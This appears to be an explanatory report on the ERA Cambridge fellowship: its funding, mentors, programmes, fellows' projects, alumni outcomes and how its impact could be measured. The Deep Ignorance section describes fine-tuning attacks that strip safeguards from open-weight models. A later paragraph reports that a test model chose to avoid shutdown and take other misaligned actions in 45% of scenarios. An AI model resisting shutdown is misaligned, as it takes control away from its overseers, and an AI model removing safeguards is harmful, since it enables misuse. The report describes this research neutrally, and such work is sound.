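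ERA also gives fellows a budget for the computing power they need to run experiments on AI models. ERA calls the budget generous but gives no figure. The budget matters most to technical fellows, who may need to run the same test on a model thousands of times. The programme still ends with a symposium and written work, which can be a paper, a policy brief or code with documentation.

Fellows will receive £10,000 for the ten weeks, plus travel, visas and meals during working hours. This is £1,000 a week, about £340 a week more than fellows earned in 2024 and 2025, but those fellows also had free rooms in college. ERA now expects fellows to find and pay for their own housing. While applications were open, its home page listed lodging among the costs ERA covered, so some applicants may have expected free housing.

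### Mentors

ERA's mentors come from organisations including the University of Cambridge, the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research institute RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The mentors it named for 2024 included Josh Clymer of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities; Stephen Casper, a PhD candidate at MIT; and Robert Thomas, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Seventh Fleet. Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute also mentored in 2024, and in summer 2026 he was working with a fellow on tests of misaligned behaviour.

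The choice of mentors may influence what fellows study. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on how liability law could reduce AI risk, was a mentor in 2024, and three of the nine governance projects that year were about strict liability or punitive damages for harm caused by AI. Jesse Hoogland was also a mentor. His organisation, Timaeus, uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop, and one fellow applied the same theory to small models. But ERA accepts fellows before matching them with mentors, so it may equally have chosen mentors to fit projects the fellows already had in mind.

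### Biosecurity returns, and other programmes

ERA went back to biosecurity less than two years after dropping it. In autumn 2025 it launched a separate fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, for research on biological risks that advances in AI make worse. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* described an eight-week programme open to people from biology, public health, policy or machine learning. Suggested topics in the job adverts included testing whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons, and removing dangerous knowledge from models. For summer 2026, ERA scheduled a ten-week round on the same dates as the AI fellowship. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* lists pay of £34,125 a year pro rata, with housing.

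Part of Futerman's case has therefore held up. ERA again has people working on different risks in Cambridge at the same time, and the announcement covered natural as well as engineered biological threats. Climate change and nuclear risk have not returned as subjects. However, Christina Krawec, one of the current AI governance managers, has experience relevant to designing inspections for AI. She used to work at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

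ERA's other new programme is the Frontier AI Security Residency. The *Opportunities Board*, a job site for the effective altruism movement, advertised it in July 2026 as a programme of research and engineering on cybersecurity, hardware and the verification of AI. One of its research managers, Will Fowler, builds data-centre tools that could check whether countries or companies are keeping to future agreements on AI. The residency covers some of the same questions as the technical governance track, with more emphasis on building things.

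The strongest AI fellows can continue afterwards as Research Scholars, in full-time funded positions of six months or more. ERA also organises conferences, including the Technical AI Governance Forum on 16 August 2025. ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* lists the Leverhulme Centre and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners. ERA also helped organise an AI security forum in Las Vegas that year. Its figure of "5+ programmes a year" probably counts each round separately, since two rounds on AI, two on biosecurity and the residency already make five.

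The staff has grown with the programmes. In 2024 ERA listed nine people, five of them research managers. In June 2026 it was planning to grow from a small core team to 15 to 20 staff or more, and by December it listed 27 people. Sixteen of them were research managers: seven for the AI fellowship, six for the residency and three for biosecurity. Several of the 27 have main jobs elsewhere, so there are fewer full-time posts than people listed.

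Nandini Shiralkar remains on the team as founder. Jonathan Dannevig, a former consultant and United Nations policy officer, is programme director, and Marcus Norton, previously a lawyer and a senior leader at the environmental non-profit CDP, is director of operations. Three of the seven research managers for the AI fellowship are former fellows. Jake Charnock and Jacob Schaal took part in summer 2025. Jacob Davies took part in winter 2026 and became a research manager less than a year later.

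## What fellows produced and where they went

ERA says that many of its alumni have published in leading journals and at conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Three projects have enough of a public record to distinguish the fellowship's contribution from other people's. ERA or its partners publicised all three, so they are probably better than the average fellowship project.

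### Screening DNA orders, 2022

Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, two biosecurity fellows, examined whether it was technically feasible for companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories to check orders for dangerous sequences. Officials had issued guidance asking the companies to do so. Rebuilding an eradicated virus such as smallpox becomes easier as custom-made DNA gets cheaper and desktop machines that produce it become more common.

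They reviewed the methods in use and under development and compared the two main approaches. In list-based screening, a company compares each order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms. The other approach uses machine learning to predict what a sequence would do, which might catch a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the list. By December 2022 the pair had written a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review, according to CSER.

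Pálya kept working on the subject. Acelas writes in *AI to screen DNA orders*, a funding application for a joint project, that Pálya wrote briefs for several parts of the UK government and worked with the Royal Society of Biology to include screened DNA in its publication guidance. In early 2023 Pálya also co-wrote a journal paper comparing two possible American rules. Congress could require DNA companies to screen their orders, or the government could require federally funded researchers to buy only screened DNA.

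Later that year the US government chose to attach conditions to funding. It withdrew them in mid-2025, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* recounts. Nothing connects the original decision to Pálya's paper, and policy analysts had been recommending common screening standards for well over a decade.

The fellowship paid for ten weeks of work and put the pair in touch with Lalitha Sundaram, their mentor at CSER. But Pálya had proposed the project. Acelas does not mention the fellowship and names a different mentor, Becky Mackelprang of an American engineering biology consortium. Pálya and Acelas have since raised $26,000 of the $48,000 they wanted for free software that would help DNA companies vet customers who place suspicious orders. Delaney moved into AI policy.

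### A UN role in governing AI, 2023

Claire Dennis came to Cambridge straight from a master's degree at Princeton, where she had worked on climate and AI policy. She had only just made AI her main subject. For her project, she and Jason Hausenloy of the United Nations University wrote a working paper for an AI advisory body that the UN had recently announced.

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argued in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that the UN should focus on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Developers do not fully understand how these models work, and tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model is safe. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can copy it across borders.

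They then considered proposals for a new international institution and concluded that the UN could not simply copy an existing one. They recommended that the UN build agreement on norms rather than become a technical regulator, since a few mostly American companies held the expertise and computing power. Their eight recommendations included consulting countries on how much risk was acceptable, opening companies' safety plans to international scrutiny and helping poorer countries take part.

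The plan was meant to give regulators time to learn. However, the paper also described models as going out of date within a year, and unenforced norms may not slow companies enough for regulators to catch up.

The UN did choose to build consensus. By July 2026 it had a scientific panel on AI and was holding its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026). The essay criticised the UN for looking only at the demand for AI and not its supply. Crediting the working paper with the UN's choice would be a mistake, because the paper had no peer review and many other people were advising the UN at the time.

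ERA's contribution is easier to see here than in the DNA project. Dennis was new to the field and spent part of the eight weeks learning about it. Her mentor, Carlos Gutierrez, worked with the Future of Life Institute and the OECD. The paper came out the month after the fellowship ended, and she told ERA that the programme had been "a pivotal step" in her career. She later advised the UN University centre that published the paper, according to UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis*, and did research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an institute that studies AI policy. But she already had experience in public service and international organisations, so she might have entered AI policy without ERA.

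### Deep Ignorance, 2025

The most technical of the three projects concerns open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to download and retrain. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, but a user can remove these with a few hundred steps of further training (fine-tuning). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from the data before training would make a model harder to misuse.

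They took biology as their example. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Over 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the data. The researchers deleted the rest or, in a milder version, passed some of them to a small classifier that tried to separate risky text from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

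The researchers used harmless questions on related biology to measure dangerous knowledge safely. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. These models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

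The filtered models also resisted tampering, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, but it did not have this effect on the filtered models.

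A filtered model can still use the missing information if an attacker pastes it into the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for anyone with the right equipment. O'Brien and colleagues thought good data for the attack would be harder to get, since the research dataset and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop an amateur, but it would hardly stop a government.

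ERA paid part of the costs of Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and training. Stephen Casper, an ERA mentor in 2024, led the attacks. The original idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the open research group where O'Brien worked. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, says ERA had a "big counterfactual impact" on the project and on how the team spread its results. Advice from his research manager, speakers and other fellows had made him focus on reaching people at the leading AI companies.

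The timing supports a limited version of that claim. The fellowship began on 29 June and the paper appeared in August, so O'Brien had probably done much of the research before he arrived. The fellowship could plausibly have helped him present and spread a nearly finished paper in those few weeks. The effect of that help is harder to judge, because several large developers had already mentioned filtering their training data.

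O'Brien built on this work the following year in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model as a baseline to study whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. Faced with scenarios such as a chance to avoid being shut down, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. Filtering, which had worked well against dangerous knowledge, therefore improved behaviour less than adding good examples did. The scenarios offered only two choices, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would act on a long task.

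This paper is later work by a former fellow, not a product of the fellowship. It thanks Casper and Robert Kirk, another former ERA mentor, but credits the work to Geodesic Research, a project of Meridian Cambridge, and does not mention ERA.

### What ERA says about its alumni

ERA's alumni page lists 27 of the more than 200 people ERA has supported. ERA chose these 27 because they are working to reduce risks from frontier AI.

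| Type of employer | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research and advocacy | 12 | GovAI (4), RAND (2), Institute for Law & AI (2), four others |
| Technical AI safety organisations | 6 | Apollo Research, Timaeus, Conjecture and three others |
| Government AI institutes | 4 | UK AI Security Institute (3), US AI Safety Institute (1) |
| Universities and academic institutes | 2 | Harvard, Mila |
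| Other | 3 | Coefficient Giving, Inference Magazine, Entrepreneur First |

The list shows that some fellows reach respected employers, including ERA's own funder, Coefficient Giving, but not how many do. By design, it omits anyone who left the field or joined an AI company to make models more capable.

Some entries are also out of date. ERA still lists Dennis at GovAI but says elsewhere on the same page that she is now at Microsoft. Her biography in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper she co-wrote, places her at GovAI in January 2026. ERA also uses the old name of the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed in 2025.

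Old testimonials can mislead in the same way. Iyngkarran Kumar, a 2023 fellow, said that year that it was "highly likely" he would not have his current position without the fellowship. He was referring to a one-year research assistant job at the Transformative Futures Institute, but ERA now lists him at GovAI, so a reader could easily assume he meant that job.

ERA was more careful in 2023, when it published the six alumni stories that it later used to defend covering AI alone. It warned that the six were not a representative sample and that it did not intend their stories as proof of impact. The stories are still more informative than the list, because they describe what people did before and after the fellowship. Sarah, who had worked on nuclear risk, became a data scientist at the European Commission, studying early warning of conflicts. She later took on a joint project with CSER and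 another research group, which she thought would almost certainly not have happened without the fellowship. Charlie, who had studied whether protests could slow AI, was unsure he would stay in the field. Most of the others were still studying or looking for their next position.

That year ERA also estimated that about 80% of its alumni were still doing work relevant to existential risk, and about 60% were doing direct research. These estimates cover all alumni rather than a selected few, so they are better evidence than the list or the stories. But there were only about 34 earlier fellows, most of them still studying, and ERA based the figures on personal contacts and what it called "rough googling". The true figures were probably lower, because people who stay in a field are easier to find and more likely to keep in touch with the organisers.

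### Fellowships before and after ERA

The best career data come from outside ERA. Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 84 from ERA, and recorded whether each had done another fellowship before or after.

| Fellowship | People | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
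| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

ERA fellows were more likely to do another fellowship afterwards than to have done one before. At MATS, a large AI safety research programme, participants were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship beforehand as to do one later.

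With only 84 people, chance could account for part of ERA's high figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share *p* among *n* people:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Of the 84 ERA fellows in the dataset, 17 (20.2%) went on to another fellowship, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 13% to 30%. Even the lower end is above the 11.1% for the whole dataset, so ERA fellows probably go on to another fellowship more often than average. However, MATS and GovAI make up more than half of the dataset and lower the average. ERA's rate is close to those of Talos and Apart.

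The interval also assumes a random sample, but the 84 depend on whose profiles Clay could find and how much each person had written in theirs. ERA's figures may also reflect its age, because fellows from 2021 or 2022 had fewer AI safety fellowships to do before ERA and have had longer to do another since.

Clay found 13 links between ERA and GovAI, and no other pair of programmes had more. He found six between ERA and MATS. He counted moves in both directions, so some of the 13 people may have gone to GovAI first.

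This may mean that ERA prepares people for more advanced programmes. Catherine Brewer, for example, joined the Cambridge fellowship in 2022 after her first year at Oxford, spent the next summer as a fellow at GovAI and now works at Coefficient Giving. Or it may mean that eight weeks isn't enough to change career, so a funder has to pay twice. Clay thought it was not very efficient for so many people to do a second fellowship. A reader replied that some people may need six months of funding and mentoring rather than three.

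The readings are compatible, and the data can't show how many people fit each. It would help to know whether the 17 had looked for jobs first. If they had looked and failed to find one, ERA's programme was probably too short for them, whereas if they had turned down a job offer for a second fellowship, it had probably prepared them well enough for work. Clay found no later fellowship for about 80% of ERA's fellows.

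### Measuring counterfactual impact

Even a complete record of fellows' careers would not show what difference ERA made. If 80% of fellows work on AI safety three years later and 75% would have done so anyway, the programme changed five careers in every hundred. If only 20% would have done so anyway, it changed sixty. ERA's alumni page and Clay's dataset would look the same in both cases.

Sarah, Kumar and the 2025 fellow all said that something would probably not have happened, or would have gone differently, without the programme. Such statements are most believable when they are specific, like Sarah's about a particular project. But fellows can't observe the summer they would otherwise have had, and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit.

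The 2022 joint survey had no comparison group either. In 2023 ERA wrote that it was evaluating its impact in-house and might publish the results. It does not appear to have published them by December 2026.

The most practical test would be to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In 2023, for example, 49 people were interviewed but did not get a place. Applicants just below the cut-off are usually much like those just above it. ERA could follow both groups for three years, using public profiles as Clay did, and compare how many worked in the field. The difference would be a reasonable estimate of the fellowship's effect. ERA would have to compare people within the same track, because it fills places in each track separately.

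Some rejected applicants would join MATS, GovAI or another programme instead, which would shrink the difference. The test would still be useful, because a funder deciding whether to support ERA needs to know what it adds when other fellowships exist. It would not address Futerman's point that the next candidate for a fellow's job might have been almost as good.

The main practical difficulty is sample size. Suppose that 14 of 20 fellows near the cut-off were working in AI safety after three years, compared with 10 of 20 rejected applicants. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about minus 10 to plus 50, so the fellowship might have had no effect. If the percentages were the same with 100 people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 33 points. ERA could reach that size by taking 20 people on each side of the cut-off from each of the five cohorts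 it has completed since 2023, although three-year results for the latest cohort would not be available until 2029.
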